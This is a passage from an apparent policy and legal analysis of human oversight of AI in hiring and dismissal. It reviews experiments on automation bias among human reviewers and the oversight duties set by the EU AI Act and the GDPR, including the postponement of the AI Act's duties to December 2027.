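Green considers this kind of reassurance harmful. He cites Austria's public employment service, which used an algorithm to help decide what support to give job seekers. The agency praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it described the result as only a "second opinion" that staff would review. This let it take credit for the algorithm's successes and blame employees for its failures. Green argues that requiring human oversight makes this easier because it gives the public a false sense of security about tools that should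 never have been in use.

The same could happen in a warehouse. If employees accept an unfair dismissal more readily because a manager's name is on it, her involvement helps the employer at their expense. So the acceptance argument is a poor reason for a legal requirement unless the manager also does something that deserves the employees' trust, such as listening to them or correcting mistakes. The argument also depends on current attitudes, which may change as people get used to AI.

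### Keeping skills

Bainbridge observed that operators who monitor a process lose the skill to run it, and that the first generation of monitors relied on skills they had learned doing the job by hand, which their successors would not have. This lack of skill becomes a problem when the automation hands over control, which tends to happen when something has already gone wrong.

Elish gives the example of Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot returned control to the crew. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor. When the plane stalled, one of them raised its nose, although the basic remedy is to lower it, and all 228 people on board died. Elish reports that lost skills may have been a primary cause, along with confusing alarms and controls that hid each pilot's actions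 from the other.

However, the skills argument gives little support to the usual form of human control. A manager who approves a thousand recommendations a year gets no practice in judging people's work. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, training them on simulators. An employer could similarly have managers decide one case in ten before the software shows its answer. This would take time, but the company would also learn how often managers and the software disagree and could check which was right.

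The strength of the skills argument depends on what happens if the system stops. Bainbridge notes that when shutting a process down is simple and cheap, the obvious solution is to do so automatically. A company whose dismissal software fails can postpone dismissals for a month. If its scheduling software fails on a Sunday night, somebody has to know how to fill Monday's shifts. So the skills argument is stronger for scheduling than for dismissals, although most of the other arguments are stronger for dismissals.

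### Barring a system instead of supervising it

Green asks why anyone would use a system that needs constant correction. Policies that call for frequent overrides assume that the algorithm either is unreliable or leaves out something essential. In both cases, he argues, the right response is to fix it, or to stop using it if it can't be fixed. Bainbridge made a similar argument about industrial plants, writing that a process "should not be built" if it can fail within seconds, no automatic response is reliable, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

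Green also wants "red lines" for tools that would be unjust even if they worked perfectly, such as facial recognition and predictive policing. One drawback of reliable oversight is that it would make it harder for critics to argue against using such tools at all. The nearest case at work is intrusive monitoring, since many people object to being watched, even with oversight.

For any decision that doesn't cross a red line, Green asks how much individual judgement it needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, with a higher standard where more is at stake. If a decision needs little judgement and the algorithm has passed rigorous, open tests, he would let the algorithm make it with light supervision at most, because too much human involvement could make the results worse. Calculating overtime pay might qualify. If a decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he would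 have people decide without it. In mixed cases, people should also decide alone unless experiments show that they do better with the algorithm's help. Dismissal needs a lot of judgement, so under this scheme a company would have to show that even well-tested software improves managers' decisions before using it.

Green's scheme is for governments. An agency would have to justify the algorithm in a public report, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Most private employers don't answer to such a body, so a union or a regulator, for example, would have to approve the algorithm instead. Barring a system also gives the decision back to the managers whose inconsistency was often the reason for buying it. Many Americans told Pew they expected AI to treat job applicants more equally than people do. Green replies that organisations can limit their staff's discretion in other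 ways, and that rejecting an algorithm doesn't mean leaving everything as it was. An employer that bans dismissal software still needs a way to stop a manager from firing people she dislikes.

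## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch AI errors

Green would keep software out of dismissals unless experiments showed that managers decide better with its help. Researchers have run many experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice, mostly about job applicants or patients. The medical experiments are especially useful because a diagnosis usually has a known right answer.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

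*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that people make when they accept a machine's output too readily. In errors of commission, automation bias leads them to follow wrong advice. In errors of omission, they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. A manager makes an error of commission if she dismisses the warehouse worker because the software recommended it, and an error of omission if she overlooks an injured worker because his figures look fine.

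Wrong AI suggestions can make reviewers much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the researchers had made up but attributed to a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which established trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly. The experiment was close to a worst case, because frequent mistakes followed ten perfect answers.

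People also reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion or under-reliance. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research in which participants who overestimated their performance relied too little on an accurate AI. People tend to discount advice that is far from their first judgement.

The same reviewer can accept wrong AI advice and reject correct advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calls rejecting wrong advice a "corrective override" and rejecting correct advice a "detrimental override." Review reduces errors only if corrective overrides outnumber detrimental ones.

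In an invented example, an AI system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 of the 100 but wrongly overrides 45 of the 900 right ones. That leaves 100 − 40 + 45 = 105 errors, five more than without her. She is eight times as likely to override a wrong decision (40%) as a right one (5%), so she isn't overriding at random. But right decisions are nine times as common as wrong ones, so she reduces the number of errors only if she is more than nine times as likely to override a wrong one.

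### The Joint Research Centre experiment

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose whom to hire or lend to. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The applicants were 528 members of the public. They had spent five minutes adding up numbers and had played a game in which they received a loan, which then tripled, and decided how much to pay back. HR professionals earned more if one of the applicants they hired had solved more sums, and bankers earned more if one of their borrowers had repaid more.

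The researchers trained two kinds of AI model on the applicants' results. The "fair" kind used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" kind also used gender and nationality, and its grades strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Leaving out those two characteristics lowered the models' accuracy from about 91% to 85%. Roughly a third of the professionals got advice from a fair AI, a third from a generic one, and a third got none. Each judged 12 pairs of applicants. Those with AI advice saw each applicant's overall grade and how much each characteristic had contributed to it.

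The researchers told people using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told those using the fair AI that it would not. The professionals followed both equally often. A conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues puts the rate at 55%, slightly above the 50% expected from a coin toss. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. However, the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants, so the advice may be worse for new applicants.

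Even so, the advice changed who was chosen. Professionals without AI favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, professionals discriminated against women instead, and against Italians. A weak influence can change who is chosen if it always goes in the same direction. If software always recommended the man, and people who would otherwise choose men and women equally often agreed with it 55% of the time, they would hire 55 men for every 45 women.

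Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias, which fairly describes how rarely they followed the advice. But to prevent discrimination, a reviewer has to reject the discriminatory part of the advice and keep the rest, and these professionals did not. Their own preferences for certain kinds of applicant affected their choices as much with AI as without it.

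### What the interviews and workshops added

After the experiment, 13 of the professionals took part in one-hour interviews and two-hour group workshops, where they thought aloud while repeating some of the choices. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. This is a failure of what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions, and a better screen or a clearer explanation wouldn't fix it.

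The reviewers were happy for AI to analyse data, less happy for it to guide decisions, and least willing to let it judge an applicant's softer qualities. They thought they could judge those qualities better themselves, so they doubted the AI's interview grades. They wanted to know when to override the software, and complained that nobody told them whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well.

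The 13 participants were volunteers, so their answers suggest explanations for the results but can't show how common each attitude is. They considered the experiment relevant to their work but criticised the choice of characteristics and the format of the advice. Fourteen researchers on fair AI discussed the results in a separate workshop, and eight policymakers met in a third. The researchers and policymakers wanted the authorities to check the outcomes of decisions made with AI, as well as whether an organisation had followed the rules.

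### The University of Washington experiment

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found much closer agreement between people and AI. They analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States, recruited online and paid to screen CVs for one of 16 jobs, such as nurse practitioner or housekeeper. Each shortlist had two white men and two Asian, Black or Hispanic men, all equally qualified, and a fifth man who lacked the qualifications. Names and membership of student or community groups indicated race. Participants had four minutes to choose three of the five.

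Each participant did this four times, first without AI advice and then, in random order, with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers simulated the AI. They based the moderate bias on their measurements of how often three real language models preferred white candidates, while the severely biased AI recommended only candidates of one race. Some participants saw biases that matched common stereotypes about race and status, and others saw the reverse. The table shows the results for the eight well-paid jobs.

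| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants matched the moderately biased AI almost exactly, and resisted only slightly when the bias was severe. Those who called the recommendations poor still followed them to some extent. Hiring experience made no significant difference.

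Following the AI was less careless than it looks, because the four qualified candidates were equally good and a participant who had to leave one out could reasonably follow the recommendation. Each person also saw only one moderately biased shortlist, and nobody can tell from one shortlist that an AI prefers white candidates three times out of four. A company would find such a bias by comparing hundreds of decisions, which an individual reviewer doesn't normally see.

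University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures, and many employers use it in training on unconscious bias. In the paper itself, taking the test first was associated with an increase of about 13% in the preference for Black or Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. The estimate also combines choices made with and without AI advice, so it doesn't show that the test helps people resist biased AI advice. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices.

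The Washington participants followed the AI far more closely than the Joint Research Centre's professionals did, and the experiments' designs may explain much of the difference. The professionals had money at stake and could see differences between applicants, while the Washington participants were timed and had four equally good candidates. The Washington participants also chose an unqualified candidate in about 15% of trials, which the researchers excluded, so some of them weren't reading carefully. In both experiments, biased advice led to biased choices.

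### Comparing a team with the better of the two alone

Unlike the hiring experiments, which measure bias, most research on people working with AI measures accuracy. The standard summary is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. These experiments predate the systems companies use now, but later trials have found the same main pattern.

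On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Standard deviations are the usual unit for comparing experiments that use different scales. The shortfall was 0.27 when people had to choose between fixed options, as in most employment decisions. When they had to create something, such as a text, people with AI did 0.19 better than the better of the two alone, but this gain could have been due to chance.

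The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. One of the experiments shows both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

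This means the argument for using human review to catch errors gets weaker as AI improves, at least where the reviewer has no information of her own. That matters less to a company that has to keep a manager in charge for other reasons. Such a company can compare the manager's decisions with and without AI, and on average the AI helped.

For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 exam-style questions each. The physicians first answered on their own, then saw an AI system's answer with links to its sources and could change theirs. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

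According to the published counts, the AI alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%), so the doctors did worse with the AI than it did without them. If the doctors are treated as reviewers of the AI's answers, they corrected 31 of its 92 wrong answers (34%) and replaced 67 of its 644 right answers with wrong ones (10%). That raised the number of errors from 92 to 128 (92 − 31 + 67). The doctors were about three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to replace a right one with a wrong one. Because the AI was right seven times as often as it was wrong, that ratio had to be more than seven for their review to reduce errors. The AI was based on Llama 4 Scout, an open model far weaker than the best systems of late 2026, so doctors would probably find it harder to improve on a current system.

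### Training and explanations

One possible remedy is to teach reviewers about AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included evaluating AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

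Doctors given flawed AI advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the difference after adjustment was 14 points. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the flawed advice lowered scores on the altered cases by about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. But 20 hours of training were not enough to prevent the loss, even though the doctors could ignore the AI entirely.

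The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and people with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. Training doesn't reduce that extra work, but an employer could do so cheaply by making it as quick to reject a recommendation as to accept it.

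Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI explanations made no significant difference on average. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task oneself. Checking was probably easy in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which tested an assistant for reviewing cases where a court may rule against someone who hasn't responded. The assistant pointed reviewers to the evidence for each requirement, such as the date of the last payment. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and reviewing time fell by more than a quarter.

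But evidence can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In the dermatology experiment, some doctors had the right answer and then saw a wrong one from the AI. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the questions with convincing sources may have been harder. The format of the AI's explanation matters too. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice.

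With a link to the picking log, the warehouse manager could easily confirm that a worker was below target. She wouldn't learn that he had been working in the heavy bay, because the software never recorded that. An explanation helps a reviewer check the information the software used, but she may need to ask about what is missing.

### Feedback on how decisions turn out

Explanations may be more useful when people can learn from results. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 papers behind the Vaccaro study and found that only 10 had a condition in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 tasks with no practice or feedback.

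When participants had explanations but no feedback, human-AI teams did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. When participants had both, teams did 0.30 better, though the uncertainty range includes zero. No experiment randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain these results. Still, it makes sense that people can't learn when to trust an AI if they never find out when it was wrong.

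Employers will find it hard to give managers feedback on hiring and dismissal decisions. A company seldom learns that it rejected a good applicant, because the applicant goes to work elsewhere, and it can't observe how a dismissed employee would have done. It could give managers old cases with known outcomes, such as people it hired against the software's advice. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) suggests showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, which doesn't require such cases.

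### Deciding first, and a second reviewer

*AI Watchdog* reports that in one-off decisions, requiring people to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's advice reduces automation bias more reliably than giving them explanations. Timing also seems to matter in medicine. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that physicians rarely switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one, but were more open to wrong suggestions that appeared early.

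Having people decide before they see the AI's answer doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment in which 373 participants predicted violence by psychiatric patients. Three similar measures failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, and they were least effective for people who don't enjoy thinking hard. The dermatologists in the Chanda experiment decided first too, but of the 48 right answers they gave when the AI was wrong, they still gave up 17. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that compared showing doctors the AI's opinion before and after they formed their own. Both arrangements improved their diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but neither clearly beat the AI alone.

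Another common proposal is to add a second reviewer. The effect depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose the company in the invented example adds a reviewer who is as accurate as the first and makes mistakes independently. If both must agree to override the AI, they correct 16 of its 100 errors (40% of 40%) and wrongly overturn about 2 of its 900 correct decisions (5% of 5%), leaving about 86 errors, compared with 105 with one reviewer. If either can override it alone, they correct 64 errors and wrongly overturn about 88 correct decisions, leaving about 124 errors, which is worse than with one reviewer.

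Real reviewers wouldn't be independent, because they would see the same score and might share the same prejudices, so requiring them to agree would help less. A company might still prefer to let either reviewer stop a dismissal, if it considers a wrongful dismissal much worse than keeping someone it had reason to dismiss.

The second reviewer could also be an AI system. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models as overseers in 4,551 judgements on whether work complied with rules. Detailed records of how the work had been done made some models confidently reject correct work, but did not make the models miss errors. An AI reviewer can therefore also produce too many detrimental overrides.

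### From the experiment to the workplace

AI errors may be far more common in experiments that plant them than they are at work. The AI's advice was wrong in 30% of the later mammograms and in half of the cases given to the Pakistani doctors who received flawed advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that, in a randomised trial with real software, the AI was wrong in 120 (2.3%) of 5,264 assisted diagnoses, and pathologists became less accurate with it in 32 (0.6%). Rare errors do less harm in total but may be harder to spot, because a reviewer who has seen hundreds of correct recommendations has little reason to expect a wrong one.

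The tasks were also brief. The Washington experiment took about 25 minutes, too little time for a reviewer to learn a system's weaknesses or get bored with it. Participants worked alone, whereas the warehouse manager could ask the shift leader why someone was slow, and might have a boss who wants the recommendation approved. Nobody could appeal the participants' decisions. In practice, a rejected applicant or dismissed worker who complains can supply a fact the reviewer lacked, and a manager who expects to defend her decision may look at it more carefully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

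According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a better test of human review in hiring would randomly assign people to decide alone, with an AI prediction, or with an AI prediction whose reasons link to evidence. Researchers would record how long people took, how many errors they corrected and how serious the remaining errors were.

The closest evidence from ordinary work comes from Denmark and is more favourable to human involvement. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, the recruiter saw a list of candidates recommended by AI. She could use or skip the list, and then search a database of more than 180,000 CVs herself. The researchers measured whether qualified men and women had an equal chance of being selected.

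Recruiters who searched without AI produced fairer lists than the AI did alone. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's recommendations and then searched for more candidates. Unlike reviewers who only approve or reject recommendations, these recruiters could look for people the AI had missed. The system also hid names, photos and gender, which left less room for the recruiters' own prejudices.

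Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, partly based on how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the difference may reflect the kinds of job as well as the method. Jobindex doesn't know who was hired, and Kaya works for the company. The study measured fairness between men and women, not whether the recruiters found the best candidates.

Kaya and Bogers also cite an earlier experiment by Dell'Acqua, who calls the problem "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but with higher-quality AI they did worse than inexperienced recruiters. Buying more accurate software may therefore make a company's experienced reviewers less attentive.

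## What European Union law requires

Suppose a logistics company receives 400 applications for a shift supervisor job and uses software to score and rank the applicants from their CVs. The recruiter opens the top 20 files and invites five people to an interview, and the software sends everyone else a rejection. The EU's AI Act would not require her to open the other 380 files, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, might. The GDPR has applied since 2018, while the AI Act's rules for such tools do not apply until December 2027.

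### Why the tool counts as high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses, and point 4 covers employment. The first part of point 4 covers recruitment, including targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The second covers software for decisions on existing workers' terms, promotion and dismissal, for allocating tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits, and for monitoring and evaluating their performance. The warehouse software that counts each worker's picks would fall under the second part if it uses AI. According to Recital 57, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's rules, these uses are listed because such systems can affect careers, livelihoods and workers' rights.

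A vendor can still argue that its tool is harmless. Under Article 6, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence the decision. To qualify, the system must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of something a human has already completed
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
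- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work or their reliability. A tool that scores job applicants from their CVs profiles them, so the exception does not cover it.

*Employment*, the European Commission's set of draft examples, shows which hiring software counts as high-risk. Software that organises CVs into a searchable database is exempt, and so is software that only schedules interviews. A tool that produces a "top 5" list is high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input for the decision. The same goes for software that runs background checks and labels applicants as low, medium or high risk, because the labels have largely settled who advances before anyone formally reviews the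 files. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, concludes that having a human in the loop doesn't by itself change the classification.

The vendor initially judges whether its own product is exempt. It must document its reasoning and register the system, and a regulator can demand the documents. The Commission was supposed to publish final guidelines by 2 February 2026, but Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described them as a draft on 12 November.

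Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Human control does not exempt hiring software from this ban. Neto Galvão and Le Quellenec (2026), in *Five Steps for Amended EU AI Act Compliance*, give the example of a video interview that scores a candidate's enthusiasm from their face, and add that some tools of this kind are still on the market. The ban is the closest EU law comes to the "red lines" that Green proposes.

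### What the vendor must make possible

Article 14 is the AI Act's main rule on human oversight, and it is addressed to the provider, in this case the vendor of the CV tool. The vendor must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build the safeguards into the software or tell the employer which ones to put in place, or both. The people who oversee the tool must be able to do five things:

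- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults, for example that it marks down everyone with a gap in their CV
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly, for example by knowing whether a score of 71 compares the applicant with the others or predicts how well she would do the job
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
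- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The Act qualifies the whole list with "as appropriate and proportionate", so a vendor has some room to argue about how fully it must meet each item.

The item on automation bias is weak, because being aware of a bias doesn't remove it. Professionals whom the Joint Research Centre warned about a biased AI followed it no less often than others followed a fair one. The legal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for concentrating on providers, which leaves out much of what causes the bias, namely how the system is designed and the circumstances in which people use it. A vendor can put a warning on the screen but can't do much about the workload of a recruiter who has one afternoon to review 400 applications.

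All five items describe abilities. The vendor meets its duty if the recruiter can open the file ranked 212th, even if the recruiter never does. The Act goes further only for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces on camera. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The Act does not require a human in the loop in this way for hiring or dismissal.

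### What the employer must do

The logistics company is the deployer, and Article 26 sets out its duties. It must use the tool according to the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor how the tool works and suspend its use if the company has reason to think that using the tool as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also keep any logs under its control for at least six months.

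These duties match some of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. Authority corresponds to causal power, and competence and training should provide much of the epistemic access. But Article 26 doesn't address the overseer's intentions, for example if the recruiter's bonus depends on filling vacancies quickly. "Support" might include enough time to read the files, but the Act doesn't define the word and leaves the employer free to organise its own resources.

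Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. Under a separate paragraph, the company must also tell job applicants, and anyone else, when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. Neither rule gives anyone a say in whether the company buys the tool. Recital 92 leaves in place the existing European and national rules on informing and consulting staff, which in some countries are much stronger.

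An employer could therefore let the software reject 380 people by itself and still comply with Articles 14 and 26, provided it has a trained recruiter with the authority to reverse the rejections and a working procedure for monitoring them. The Act's minimum is the third of the four levels of control, where the AI decides and a human can intervene.

### The applicant's right to an explanation

An applicant rejected based on the ranking could use Article 86, which gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

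The right covers decisions that a person made with the help of AI, so it goes further than the GDPR's right to an explanation, which is tied to automated decisions. The newer right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and a commentary from AlgoSoc argues that the GDPR's right may limit its practical effect. The EU Court of Justice strengthened the GDPR right in February 2025. In a case about a credit check for a mobile phone contract, it held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in terms the person can understand.

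An explanation gives the applicant no control over the decision, and Article 86 doesn't entitle her to human review. But the explanation may still help her challenge the decision. If she learns that the tool ranked her low because of a CV gap from maternity leave, she can begin to build a discrimination claim.

### The delay to December 2027

The duties of vendors and employers were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including employment. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

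The regulation gives two reasons. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply and the national authorities that would supervise them were both late, which made compliance more expensive than the legislators had expected. Industry and member states had doubted that companies and regulators were ready, according to Pala (2026), who reported the Council's approval in June. The Commission had at first proposed linking the start to the availability of standards and other support. The final text sets fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. This lets companies plan, but the dates apply even if the standards are not ready.

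More than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions signed an open letter in November 2025 against the wider digital deregulation package that included the proposal. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about postponing the core duties while AI was developing so fast. By contrast, Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes cosmetic because they only gave the EU more time. The charge that the changes are cosmetic is hard to answer on oversight, because the 2026 law left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged.

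A vendor that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The Commission requested the standards from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* reports that the bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended one of August 2025, and that by October 2026 they had published a single standard, on quality management. To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC (2025) had decided to skip the final vote on any draft whose public enquiry went well and deal with the comments in the next version.

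The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. Its public enquiry ran until 7 October 2026 (listing by DIN, the German standards body, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the document is intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market and isn't specific to any sector. So even the finished standard would probably give much more guidance to the vendor of the CV tool than to the recruiter's employer.

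The delay also widened an exemption. The Act will apply to a high-risk system on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. The 2026 law clarifies that the exemption covers a type and model, so a vendor that sold one copy before the deadline can keep selling identical copies without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Employers who use an old system seem to be exempt as well, because the rule refers to "operators", a term the Act defines to include deployers. If the logistics company's vendor never significantly changes its system's design, the company may never have to appoint a trained overseer under the Act.

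How long the exemption lasts for a given tool depends on what counts as a significant change. An older recital equates this with a "substantial modification", which the Act measures against what the vendor planned in its first conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the requirements. A tool that predates the duties won't have had such an assessment, so regulators will need another basis for comparison. Vendors often update hiring software, so many exemptions may be short.

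The 2026 law did not postpone the chapter that contains the right to an explanation, so the right appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the law did postpone the article that defines them. A company could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. This argument seems reasonable, and a court may have to settle it.

Some duties already apply to employers. Since August 2026, companies have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, including a recruitment chatbot (Mondaq, 2026). In the EU, a voice agent like the one that interviewed applicants in the Philippines would have to identify itself as AI. Employers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Before the 2026 law softened this duty, they had to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

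### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's recitals cite online recruitment without any human intervention as an example. Unlike the AI Act, Article 22 covers any kind of software, however simple.

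Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if human involvement is only a token gesture, such as clicking a button at the end. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A manager who approves dismissals without opening the files would fail that test.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. She demanded to know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, and SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that the bank made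 the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice reasoned that people would lose their protection if only the bank's final step counted, because the bank wouldn't know how the score was calculated and the agency wouldn't have to say. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which protects people even if they never invoke it.

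The logistics company's recruiter makes real choices among the 20 applicants whose files she opens, but the ranking alone decided the outcome for the other 380, since nobody looked at them. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the company would have difficulty calling those rejections human decisions. If she had opened all 400 files and used the score as one consideration among several, her rejections would probably count as human decisions. The law is unclear on cases between these two. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment hardly drew strongly on the AI, yet its bias changed who got hired. The University of Washington participants who saw a severely biased AI behaved much more like the bank in SCHUFA, even though they were free to disagree with the AI.

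Article 22 of the GDPR allows solely automated decisions only when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Consent is doubtful in hiring, because applicants are in a poor position to refuse. Whether automation is necessary depends on how many people apply. Under the authorities' guidelines, an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need automated means to draw up a shortlist. At five minutes a CV, 20,000 applications would take one person about 1,670 hours, or more than forty weeks. The logistics company's 400 would take 33 hours, which is feasible. An employer that relies on necessity or consent can let the software decide, but must at least let the person obtain human intervention on request, express their point of view and contest the decision.

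This protection may shrink. The Commission's November 2025 package also proposed amending the GDPR to let an employer treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The 33 hours would then no longer matter. Neto Galvão and Le Quellenec reported in November 2026 that the proposal was still under negotiation.

Enforcement depends mostly on complaints, and rejected job applicants rarely know how the company reached its decision. Ride-hailing drivers in the Netherlands have had more reason to go to court, and some have relied on Article 22 of the GDPR in their cases.

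### Italy's stricter rule and its gap

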